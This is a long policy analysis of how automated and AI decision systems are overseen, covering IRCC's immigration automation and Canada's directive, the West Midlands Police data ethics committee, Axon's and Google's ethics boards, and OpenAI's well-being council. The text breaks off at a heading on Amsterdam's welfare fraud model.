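IRCC's tools are a practical way to combine automation with human control. Suppose a graduate in Halifax applies to extend her work permit. Software checks her application against rules that officers have written. If her case is routine, the software finds her eligible. An officer then considers whether she is admissible, which can depend on, for example, a criminal record, and makes the final decision. The software cannot refuse her application. If her case is not routine, an officer also assesses her eligibility and may still approve it, according to IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*.

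IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools for automated decisions. Seven approve only part of an application. The other two, for electronic travel authorisations and for Ukrainians who needed emergency travel, can give final approval in some cases. Several models use rules from data analysis as well as officers' own rules. IRCC began with a 2018 pilot that sorted online visa applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*.

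When a department automates only favourable findings, the software's mistakes rarely deprive an applicant of anything, and officers have more time for difficult cases. In a hypothetical department, officers spend 30 minutes on eligibility for each of 10,000 applications, or 5,000 hours in total. If software approves 6,000 of them, officers can spend 75 minutes on each of the remaining 4,000 in the same time. But if the department cuts staff instead, the applicants who most need careful review don't benefit.

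A wrong approval can also cause harm. One of IRCC's tools approves the people who sponsor refugees privately. A refugee depends on her sponsor for support, so she may suffer if the software approves someone who cannot provide it. Before treating approval as the safe outcome in such cases, a department has to consider who else relies on the decision.

IRCC's own design left refusals to officers, and the directive would not have prevented the department from dropping this safeguard. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven published assessments, all at Level II. The directive requires a human to make the final decision only from Level III upward, so that rule applied to none of them.

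It is hard to judge how well the tools work. The directive requires departments to publish information on each system's effectiveness and efficiency, but IRCC's list includes neither the number of applications each tool handles nor the share of its findings that officers later reject. Waiting times give some idea of the pressure to automate. Immigration News Canada reported that study permit extensions took 162 days on average in November 2025, when IRCC published its assessment of a new model for them.

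### How sorting can influence an officer

Critics can object that software may make refusals more likely even if it never refuses anyone itself. An officer who receives a file sorted as non-routine knows that the software flagged something unusual, or at least did not classify the case as simple. In its response to the peer review, IRCC acknowledged the risk that officers might refuse more of these applications.

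A higher refusal rate in that pile would not prove the objection. Let r be the share of all applications that officers refuse, and s the share that the software sends down the routine path. If officers approve all the routine cases and their judgement does not change, the refusal rate among the others is:

r / (1 − s)

If software approves 60% of 10,000 applicants and refuses none, and officers refuse 10% of the total, the refusal rate among the cases officers see rises from 10% to 25% because the easy approvals have gone. Officers may then get used to refusing and begin to expect a reason to refuse. If this leads them to wrongly refuse 2% of the 4,000 remaining applicants, 80 people lose a permit because of the software's effect on officers.

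The department could test for this by mixing some unmarked routine files into the ordinary pile and checking whether officers refuse them more often than before. IRCC's random sample is close to such a test if staff do not know which files are in it.

The other harm is delay. People whose lives do not fit the rules for a routine case wait longer, and they may share a nationality or a pattern of work. The 2025 questionnaire includes a question on whether people could suffer from not being subject to a tool, which would reveal this problem if officials answered it seriously. However, IRCC does not have to assess tools that only assign files to officers, such as its study permit triage, because they neither make nor recommend a decision. This exemption is too broad if sorting influences officers.

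The Federal Court has shown little interest in the software behind a human decision. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 case about a refused work permit, the applicant objected to Chinook, a tool that gathers application information into a spreadsheet for officers. The court replied that a visa officer had made the decision, and that it would examine whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not AI had contributed to it. This is sensible if the officer's reasons are adequate by themselves, but it does little to help an applicant if the software influenced which files the officer viewed with suspicion. Under Huq's argument about the *Tameside* duty in English law, a court could also ask what the department had found out about the tool's reliability.

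The directive may not give applicants much to rely on. In a French-language article, the legal scholar Mabkhout uses it as an example of government directives that guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. The 2023 text left the consequences of a breach to the Treasury Board, so enforcement happens mainly within the government.

### Compliance, exemptions and the 2025 changes

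Few systems have gone through the process. Immigration accounted for nearly half of all published assessments in 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. IRCC had published eight by the end of 2023, which suggests a total of around 20 across the federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had documented more than 300 federal AI projects in 2019–20. Many of these may not have involved decisions about individuals, so the gap alone does not prove that departments broke the rules.

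IRCC told Parliament in 2023 that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that a government management review had given it a perfect score for compliance. However, the peer review published with IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for overseas visitor visas dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC states that this peer review does not cover all of the directive's considerations.

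Records for at least four other systems list a peer review, including the systems for overseas spouses and partners and for facial recognition in the passport programme. The record for IRCC's *Study Permit Extension Eligibility Model* lists an assessment and a gender-based analysis but no peer review. If the model is at Level II, like the department's earlier tools, IRCC had to publish a peer review before launch.

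Until 2023, departments did not have to publish peer reviews, and the rules did not specify when the reviews had to take place, as the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* pointed out. Amendments in April 2023 required departments to publish the reviews before launching a system.

The directive does not apply to test environments or to systems from before April 2020, so IRCC never had to assess its electronic travel authorisation tool, even though that tool can give final approval. The 2021 version excluded national security systems, but the 2023 version no longer contained that exclusion. The 2023 version did exempt independent officers of Parliament, such as the Auditor General. The directive also does not bind provinces or cities, so it would not have helped the cleaner with her city housing allowance.

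The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed broader duties. Departments would test systems for human rights infringements, record complaints and overrides, and use these records to correct faults. Humans would be able to override a system's decisions at every level. Refused applicants would learn how officers had used the software's output, which would address part of the objection about sorting. The draft also removed the duty to release the government's own source code and the section on consequences for non-compliance.

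The Treasury Board adopted amendments to the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's timeline describes them as improving transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, which a digital consultancy publishes.

In November 2025 the government published the first version of a public AI register, compiled from published assessments, answers to Parliament and access to information requests. Journalists and campaigners can now look for systems that are in the register but have no published assessment, and ask the department why.

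## The West Midlands Police data ethics committee

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has taken its data projects to a standing committee since 2019, whereas Canadian departments choose outside reviewers for one system at a time. The force had set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018, whose data scientists forecast crime and estimate which offenders are likely to cause serious harm. The committee advises the chief constable, who runs the force, and the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who holds the chief constable to account. Marion Oswald, a professor at Northumbria University and the committee's first chair, describes it in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022) as the first of its kind in UK policing.

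Crime prevention is one of the fields that the Council of Europe guidelines single out for expert committees.

### Members and procedure

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police’s Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) provide for two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant and four local residents, who need no specialist qualifications. They also reserve seats for a human rights group, an organisation that works on crime prevention or social exclusion, the police force and the commissioner's office. Members receive expenses but no pay.

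The committee judges projects against ten principles, which include necessity and proportionality, non-discrimination, sufficient human oversight and compliance with the Human Rights Act. Its advice is therefore partly based on rights, but the committee does not give legal advice and relies on the force's lawyers for that. In 2020 a member asked for an outside legal opinion on one project. The project team replied that it was not clear what a separate opinion would add.

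A proposal goes through five steps:

1. The Lab explores the data and drafts a proposal, which the force's senior managers approve.
2. Members receive the papers, usually a week before a private quarterly meeting. The Lab presents the project, answers questions and leaves the room.
3. The committee agrees on written advice. It can recommend approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection, or it can ask for more information.
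4. The chief constable decides. If the project is not purely operational, the commissioner must also agree.
5. The committee sees the project again when the force plans how to act on the results, and later when it can judge the outcome. At that point it can recommend continuing or changing course.

### The tool to predict serious violence

The best-known project to come before the committee belonged to the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), not the Lab. The Home Office funded NDAS and West Midlands Police led it, with seven other forces and the National Crime Agency as partners. In November 2019 the NDAS team presented a tool that it considered nearly ready for use. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the tool scored people already known to the police on their risk of committing a first serious violent offence with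 a gun or knife in the next 24 months.

The team turned records of crimes, custody, intelligence and organised crime groups into indicators, such as how many offences a person had committed, how closely they were linked to people charged with serious violence, and how often they had been a victim. A teenager's score could therefore depend partly on attacks by others. The team left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce bias.

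To test the tool, the team trained it on data from before 2014 and compared its predictions with what happened in 2015 and 2016. The team reported a precision of 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire. Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to do what the tool predicts, so 46 of every 100 people flagged in the West Midlands would not commit such an offence. An offence counted only if it led to a criminal charge, so the tool partly predicted whom the police would catch.

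The team argued that mistakes would have "minimal impact on individual rights", since an officer would always make the decision and the police already held the data. This is not convincing, because a high score is new information about a person, produced to help decide where to intervene. A police interviewee later acknowledged that visiting someone's home because of the tool would affect their private and family life.

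There was also reason to doubt the figures themselves, because rare events are very hard to predict precisely. Suppose the police know 100,000 people who have never committed a serious violent offence, and 100 of them will do so within two years. A tool that finds half of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 50 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, a precision of under 5%. To reach 54% with the same 50 correct flags, it could wrongly flag only about 43 of the other 99,900 people, or one in 2,300. These numbers are invented, but a committee member could have asked the team for the real ones and done the same calculation.

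### Who found the error

By spring 2020 the NDAS team had told the committee that coding errors made the tool unviable. Members commented in writing because the pandemic had prevented a meeting. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) records their comments and the replies. One member was glad that the team had "evaluated its own work" and identified the flaws, and warned that an inaccurate model could have led to coercive action against people without any reasonable basis.

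The project team found the coding error, which would not have been visible in the briefing paper the committee worked from. The committee's contribution was to object to the tool even on the figures it had. A police interviewee in a later evaluation recalled that the committee kept replying that 54% was not good enough, and that the force shelved the project partly for this reason. The interviewee said the true figure turned out to be "much, much less" than 54%.

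One committee member remembered the committee asking the force to cancel the project. In its written advice in spring 2020, however, the committee asked only for more information and for the team to come back once it had a plan. The member also called the project "most serious youth violence", which sounds more like a separate project the Lab was running at the time. The interviews took place about four years after the events, so the written advice is better evidence of what the committee asked for.

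The committee's most useful request was that the team find out why the tool had failed before trying again. Members suspected that police data might not contain the information needed to predict violence, in which case better code would not help. One member asked why the team was already looking for other problems to solve without a clear need. The team accepted that AI had limits in predicting violence and said it would develop something that gave more support to existing decisions. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022) still listed the violence tool as paused in November 2021.

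The same exchange shows how hard it can be for members to interpret a team's statistics. The team reported that another NDAS tool, which searched police records for signs of modern slavery, found 60.6% of real cases and failed to identify 17.02% of cases. A tool that finds about 61 cases in 100 misses about 39, so the 17% must be a share of some other total. The committee supported the project with minor amendments, but asked the team to state in future how many people the tool would identify, how many of those it would identify wrongly, and how many it would miss.

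Most of this is public because the commissioner published the papers. They describe the indicators, the test and its results in some detail, which seems unlikely to help anyone commit a violent offence unnoticed.

### How much the committee has changed

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the committee's first five years, in which it met 20 times. The researchers interviewed ten committee members, six people from the Lab and the police, and ten representatives of community groups. They also read the minutes and looked at two of the Lab's tools. Two of the eight researchers, including Oswald, sat on the committee, which they acknowledge could have introduced bias. The report is nevertheless quite critical in places.

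The committee's clearest influence was on a model for managing known offenders. The model estimates how likely an offender is to move on to seriously harmful crimes within two years. After the committee raised concerns about discrimination, the Lab removed records of stop and search in which officers had found nothing. These records can reflect whom officers choose to stop more than who commits crimes. The Lab also tested whether the remaining data could reveal a person's ethnicity, and found that it could not. A police interviewee said the model had remained as accurate and effective as before.

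Another supposed success, keeping data on mere suspects out of the model, is less certain. A committee member recalled advising the Lab to use data only on people whom the police had charged, but Oswald and colleagues concluded from the papers that the original model had probably not included people who were only suspects. In 2022 the Lab's own evaluation recommended adding data on suspects, and the Lab and the committee were still discussing this in June 2024. Some members worried about the presumption of innocence and about how many more people the model would flag.

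The committee also seems to have missed a serious problem with this model. The Lab's internal evaluation, which it presented in November 2022, gave these results for the period from September 2021 to April 2022:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | Share of all offenders whom the model classified correctly |
| Sensitivity | 75% | Share of future high-harm offenders whom it flagged |
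| Specificity | 93% | Share of the others whom it correctly left alone |
| Precision | 38% | Share of flagged people who became high-harm offenders |

The first three figures look less reassuring in the format that the committee had requested in 2020. Together, the figures imply that out of 1,000 offenders, about 54 went on to commit high-harm crime. The model flagged about 107 people, 66 of them wrongly, and missed 13 of the 54. A model that never flagged anyone would have been right about 94.6% of the offenders, compared with 92% for this model. Oswald and colleagues report that the minutes contain no comment from the committee on the fall in precision, and suggest that members may find it difficult to assess what such changes mean. The Lab later rebuilt the model to address the problem.

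Several interviewees pointed to projects that stopped after the committee had seen them, though the committee may not have been the cause, because the Lab also abandons ideas by itself. In July 2020, for example, the Lab told the committee that reports of tension in a community could not predict violence there with any meaningful accuracy, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020). But stopped projects do not show all of the committee's influence. Lab staff said they now warn colleagues in advance about proposals they would not want to defend in front of it.

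In their evaluation, Oswald and colleagues also question how the committee deals with human rights. Members often discuss privacy and discrimination, but the minutes explicitly mention the right to a fair trial only once. The right to life also appears once, although it can count in favour of a tool because it can require the police to protect potential victims. One member dismissed much of the discussion of necessity and proportionality as "a ritual incantation". Oswald and colleagues recommend recording which rights are at stake and why the committee reached its view. This would also help the Lab, whose staff sometimes had to guess from the minutes what had worried the members.

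### What members do not see

Members often lacked information about what officers would do with a tool. In July 2021 they complained that it was hard to judge a model's ethical impact without knowing how the force would use it. A high score could lead to an offer of help or to a search. The data scientists who presented the projects did not control this, and some police interviewees thought such questions intruded on the chief constable's operational independence. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024) records that the chair asked whether a senior police representative would attend in future, even though the committee's 2019 terms provide for one.

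The six questions for an expert committee show a similar difference between the rules and the practice.

| Question | Rules of 2019 | Practice up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The commissioner, usually with the chief constable's agreement. Together they can remove a member, with written reasons | The first chair remained in place throughout |
| When does the force consult it? | Before a project goes ahead, before the force acts on the results, and afterwards | Members often heard little about tools once they were in use |
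| What may it see? | Briefing papers and the Lab's answers | It saw test results, but often not the plans for using a tool |
| Does anyone publish its advice? | Yes, unless the chief constable and the commissioner decide that it must stay secret | The commissioner had published minutes for 19 of 20 meetings |
| Does the force owe it a reply? | Yes, normally with reasons, if the force does not follow the advice | No public document systematically records which advice the force followed |
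| Can it stop a system? | No | Some projects ended partly because of its criticism |

The committee has somewhat more power than the last answer suggests. One police interviewee complained that finished tools were waiting for the committee's permission, which they did not legally need. A committee that meets every three months can delay a project by asking for more information, and a force that has promised the public independent scrutiny may not want to proceed without it.

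The committee has this informal power only over projects that reach it. Its 2019 terms covered only the Lab's work, although outside projects such as the NDAS also came before it. The chief constable could withhold a purely operational project in very exceptional circumstances, for reasons such as national security or urgency. The chief constable then had to explain this to the commissioner, but no rule required anyone to tell the committee. One member admitted there was a "tiny chance" that projects were progressing without the committee's knowledge.

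### The Maccabi Tel Aviv ban

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without the Israeli club's supporters. West Midlands Police had helped make the case for banning them, partly by citing a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the reference, and nobody caught the error before the force relied on it.

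The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, stepped down in January 2026. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The investigation covers all of the force's planning for the match, including the AI error.

There is no sign that the force had asked the committee about this use of the assistant. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* mentions neither Copilot nor the ban. This is weak evidence, because the report describes only selected projects and mostly covers the period before the match. But under the committee's 2019 terms, an office assistant would have fallen outside its remit unless the Lab was involved. The committee updated its terms in 2024/25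 and took the longer name in the report's title, which suggests a wider role.

With a wider remit, the committee could have advised on the assistant before officers used it, although it could not have checked the intelligence for a football match. For example, it could have recommended that officers trace every factual claim to an original source. A list of past fixtures would have quickly exposed this error. But the force can only ask for advice on tools that its managers know about. They can easily notice the Lab's models, which take months to build and need data, staff and approval, but any officer with an assistant on their computer can start using it for a new purpose in an afternoon. Quarterly meetings about individual projects will miss most such uses, so the force would need rules for all staff and regular checks on what they do.

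### The panel's future and its imitators

The panel was still active in 2024/25, according to its latest annual report. It reviewed an AI chatbot for 101, the police's non-emergency number, several times. Members were concerned that callers might think they were talking to a person, and that the chatbot could not handle language difficulties or emergencies. The force then introduced a notice to callers and a way to reach a human, which gave callers some control.

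The panel also reviewed a tool that estimates whether past perpetrators or victims of stalking or harassment will be involved in high-harm crime. The panel raised the possibility that many predictions would be wrong, much as it had with the NDAS tool, and asked to see the project again after further development. The annual report cites the praise in the 2024 evaluation but omits its criticisms, such as the poor tracking of advice.

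The committee has no budget or legal existence of its own, and its future depends heavily on the police and crime commissioner, whose office provides its secretariat. In 2024 a court blocked a plan to transfer the commissioner's powers to the regional mayor. The commissioner, Simon Foster, won re-election that year and wanted to make the committee a core function of his office, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). But in November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028. Whoever takes over their work in the West Midlands will have to decide whether to keep the committee.

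Other areas have set up similar bodies. The commissioner for neighbouring West Mercia has a Data Ethics Forum, and the University of Northampton's page *West Mercia Police (Office for Police and Crime Commissioner)* lists a researcher as a member from October 2025. *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that independent experts will examine the Cambridgeshire force's use of AI, after concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust.

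Oswald and colleagues prefer a consistent national approach. Oswald (2023) had already written to the government on the committee's behalf, saying that such reviews need proper resources, support from senior leaders and a regular way of passing on lessons. For example, several forces had contributed data to the violence tool, and any of them could later buy or build something similar. With a shared record of why the tool failed, their committees could start with the question that the West Midlands members asked in 2020, whether police data can predict a person's first serious violent offence at all.

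## Company ethics boards at Axon and Google

The Council of Europe addressed its 2019 advice on expert committees to developers, most of which are companies. Axon, an American company that sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, set up an ethics board in 2018 and followed its advice on face recognition in 2019. In 2022, Axon announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers, weeks after the board had voted against a much smaller trial. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned. Google announced an outside council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later.

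### The UN standard for business

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international standard for companies, although they are not binding. Under Principle 18, a company should assess the human rights harm it may cause through its own activities or be involved in through its business relationships. It should draw on internal or external human rights expertise, or both, and meaningfully consult the people it might affect. If it cannot consult them, the official commentary suggests alternatives such as independent experts and human rights defenders. Under later principles, the company should act on its findings, check whether its response worked and be ready to account for it publicly.

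A company that designs its own ethics board can choose the standard the board applies, whereas Principle 18 refers to internationally recognised rights. It can limit the board to certain products and exclude how customers use them. It can also consult experts instead of affected people, while Principle 18 calls for consulting both.

Principle 18 is less demanding than the Council of Europe guidelines in one respect, because a company can use its own staff to meet the requirement for expertise, while the guidelines recommend independent committees.

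### How Axon's board worked

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes a board of 11 members with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others. Each could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. An established professor or lawyer could probably afford to give up that $15,000, which makes a threat to resign more credible.

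The board advised Axon but did not approve products. Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with it before launch and to explain the data, inputs and logic behind its algorithms. By 2019 Axon had never refused a request for information, and it had presented so much at early meetings that members had little time for discussion. Axon then paid the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, $20,000 towards the cost of running the board and preparing the report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

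Members of Axon's ethics board signed limited confidentiality agreements. They could discuss a product once it was public, but had to stay silent about one that Axon never brought to market. If the board persuaded Axon to abandon an idea early, the public might never hear of it.

By the UN standard, the board was weakest in its contact with affected people. In April 2018, about 40 civil rights and community groups told the board in a letter that it would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities, including former prisoners. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, some because of the confidentiality agreements. The board acknowledged that it was not diverse enough and said it had "at least one member from affected communities".

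The Axon board's method was only partly based on human rights. Its framework for evaluating products covered privacy, racial bias and violations of constitutional or other legal rights, but international human rights appeared only in the last item on its list of possible costs. The board's advice on customers' conduct was closer to Principle 18. Axon had argued that it could not dictate how police used its products, but the board urged it to design products that were hard to misuse and easy to audit.

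### The advice on face recognition

In its 2019 report, Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. At the least, the technology would have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board postponed the question of whether using it on body cameras could ever be ethical.

The board also objected to describing a system as "99% accurate", for example, and preferred to discuss false positives and false negatives separately. The West Midlands model for known offenders shows why the distinction matters, because it was 92% accurate but wrong about most of the people it flagged. The board was especially concerned about false positives in the search for wanted people, because they could lead an officer to expect hostility from an innocent person.

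Axon agreed on the day the report appeared, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). The Register (2019) noted that the ban was not permanent and that Axon would continue its research.

Axon gave up fairly little when it agreed. The company had told the board that no staff were working on adding face matching to a product, and body camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift. But Axon dominated the American market for body cameras, and its public commitment made it harder to reverse course quietly.

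### The vote on armed drones

Axon and the board spent more than a year discussing Project ION, a Taser mounted on a drone. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need. They had also begun a public report.

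On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced it would develop Taser drones that would be stationed in schools and other public places and respond to AI-powered surveillance. The board had never evaluated this use. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, a step its operating principles required.

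Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role as advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time they objected to the scale of the surveillance and to Axon's decision to bypass them. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had supported it.

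Axon paused the programme as the members left. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith had defended the idea days earlier as a way to save lives. In a statement quoted by Government Fleet, he now called it "an idea, not a product" and said it was a long way off.

Axon kept pursuing drones after the pause. At a conference the following January, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. In July 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and ground robots. That September, Axon told The Markup that armed drones were still at an early stage and that it had none for sale.

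In January 2023 the former members published the reasons for their vote. They recommended that a human always make the decision to use force, but did not think this would be enough. A remote operator sees the target as a figure on a screen and often shares the decision with a team. Both factors could weaken the operator's sense of responsibility and lead to more use of force.

### The replacement council

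In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes it as an independent group of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. Its membership may bring it closer to people affected by policing, as the civil rights groups had wanted in 2018.

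The council appears to be less independent than the old board. The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that Axon's website contained neither the council's operating principles nor any public reports. Axon declined to make council members available for interviews. It had also apparently removed the old board's reports from its site, although the Policing Project still published them. Axon later offered the council's year-end report for 2023. In its proxy statement to shareholders, Axon (2026) still lists the council among its governance structures and says that the council gives directors insight into responsible technology.

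### Face recognition in Edmonton

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon body cameras. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, about 50 officers took part. The system looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and another 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. Trained staff reviewed matches later, and officers on patrol did not learn of them, so a false match could not lead directly to a confrontation. However, Axon hopes later versions can help officers in the field.

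Smith announced the trial in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025). He wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its advisory council, but did not say what the council had advised or whether it had supported the trial. He also presented the 2019 decision as the company's own and did not mention the board that had asked for it.

The old board's advice offers a way to assess the trial.

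| The board's position in 2019 | The Edmonton trial |
|---|---|
| Accuracy must improve greatly and be equal across groups | Axon reports much better accuracy, but acknowledges that distance, lighting and angle can affect results more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of benefits should come first | The trial is meant to produce some of this evidence |
| Customers should not be able to customise the technology completely | Axon limits matching to a watch list, but each police force decides who is on it |
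| Adoption needs an open, democratic process | The Edmonton Police Commission reviewed the trial beforehand, but Friedman objects that local legislators did not debate it |

Axon can reasonably reply that measuring benefits in the field requires a trial. Friedman himself called a pilot "a great idea", but wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and allow more expert scrutiny. The concern in the first row is harder to answer, because Axon's own statement leaves doubt about whether the technology works equally well for everyone.

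The police commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections. The force sent its privacy impact assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on 2 December, the day it announced the trial, when the assessment could do little to change the design. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the commissioner said she had not approved the trial, and that the force replied that it only had to submit the assessment.

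Axon had declined to name the company that supplied the face recognition model. In April 2026, CBC News identified it from records it had obtained as Corsight AI, an Israeli company. The commissioner was still reviewing the project that month, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), and the commission expected a report from the police before any further step. Axon consulted its own council, but outsiders cannot tell whether the advice made any difference.

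### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat. Google ended the council on 4 April, saying that the council could not function as intended in the current environment.

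The council never met, so its failure does not show whether Google would have followed expert advice. Its members had less influence over Google than the company's staff had over the council. The failure does show that a company cannot make a council legitimate simply by appointing well-known people.

Defenders of James's appointment could argue that a council needs a range of political views, particularly if its advice is to persuade a divided public. But Google's list of names conflated expertise in human rights with consultation of affected people, which Principle 18 treats separately. Axon's board noted that face recognition may raise particular concerns for transgender people. Google could have consulted transgender people directly, whatever the politics of its experts, and published criteria for membership before choosing anyone.

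### OpenAI's council on well-being

More recently, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a council of researchers who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. The company had already consulted many of them informally, for instance on parental controls. The council only advises, and OpenAI says in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

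Hours after OpenAI introduced the council in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. The council's eight members unanimously warned against the feature, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access. The second fear was well founded, since OpenAI's age checks at one point misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults.

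OpenAI kept working on the feature, then postponed it indefinitely in early March 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company wanted to focus on other products and cited internal concerns and technical problems. OpenAI still intended to release the feature. The council may have contributed to the delay, but the age checks alone would have been a good reason to wait.

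OpenAI was not obviously wrong to weigh other considerations against the advice. Adults have rights to privacy and free expression, and mental health experts are not necessarily the best people to balance these against the protection of children. A human rights committee would have had to consider both. The public could have judged OpenAI's decision better if the company had published the warning with its reply. Instead, people learned of the warning from the press.

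### Respectability and constraint

Critics call company ethics boards "ethics washing". In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner warned that companies can use ethics as a substitute for legal rules. A board of respected outsiders reassures customers and lawmakers, while the company remains free to ignore it. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such boards was "a very problematic concept". Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, considers ethics useful but wants the law as a "backstop".

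In their resignation statement, former members credited the board with keeping face recognition off Axon's products, persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, and getting it to support legislation on licence plate readers. They also said that membership had let them see what police suppliers were planning and inform the public about it.

There is moderately good evidence that the board influenced Axon's products, but it is difficult to know what Axon would have done without it. Public opposition also pushed large technology companies to pause sales of face recognition to police. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told the Associated Press in 2025 that it had kept proactive face recognition off its body cameras because of its own ethical principles. Axon might also have waited without a board. The withdrawn social media tool may be better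 evidence of the board's influence, since Axon had already developed it.

The board had the least influence when Smith was strongly and personally committed to a product. He had described a school drone in a 2019 book, and the board's vote did not stop him from announcing one. The resignations probably helped bring about the pause, although many other people criticised the plan at the same time.

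Resigning publicly did more to inform people than to restrain Axon. The departing members explained what they had opposed and why, and a foundation that held Axon shares later cited the lack of consultation when it asked shareholders to vote against the drones. But the members could resign only once, and afterwards they no longer saw what Axon was developing. Axon replaced them with a council that has told the public much less.

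The charge of ethics washing is too strong for the board's first four years. It better fits the Edmonton trial, where Axon cited its council's involvement as a sign of care but did not reveal the council's advice. That advice may have been excellent, but readers of Smith's announcement cannot check.

The answers to the six questions for a committee differ considerably between Axon's two bodies.

| Question | Ethics board, 2018–2022 | Advisory council since 2022 |
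|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Axon at first, later with the members' involvement | Axon set it up, and an Axon executive led it in 2023 |
| When does Axon consult it? | Before launch, by promise, which Axon broke in 2022 | At an early stage, for a limited number of products |
| What may it see? | Data, inputs and the logic of algorithms | Axon had published no operating principles by 2023 |
| Does anyone publish its advice? | Yes, on products that were already public | Axon offers a report for 2023, but did not disclose the advice on Edmonton |
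| Does Axon owe it a reply? | No, although Axon answered publicly in 2019 | No known duty |
| Can it stop a product? | No | No |

A veto would not necessarily have improved the first board. Smith argued during the dispute that if the board had power over the company, Axon would have to give it a stronger balance of "pro-public safety views". If the company appoints the members, it can respond to a more powerful board by choosing people who are more likely to agree with it.

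The first board's rules on access and timing were good, but nobody outside Axon could enforce them, and the Council of Europe's committee had dropped public scrutiny of company committees from its guidelines. A public customer could still provide part of this enforcement and scrutiny through its contract. For example, Edmonton's police could have required Axon, as a condition of the trial, to publish its council's advice and a reply before anyone switched on the cameras.

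## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

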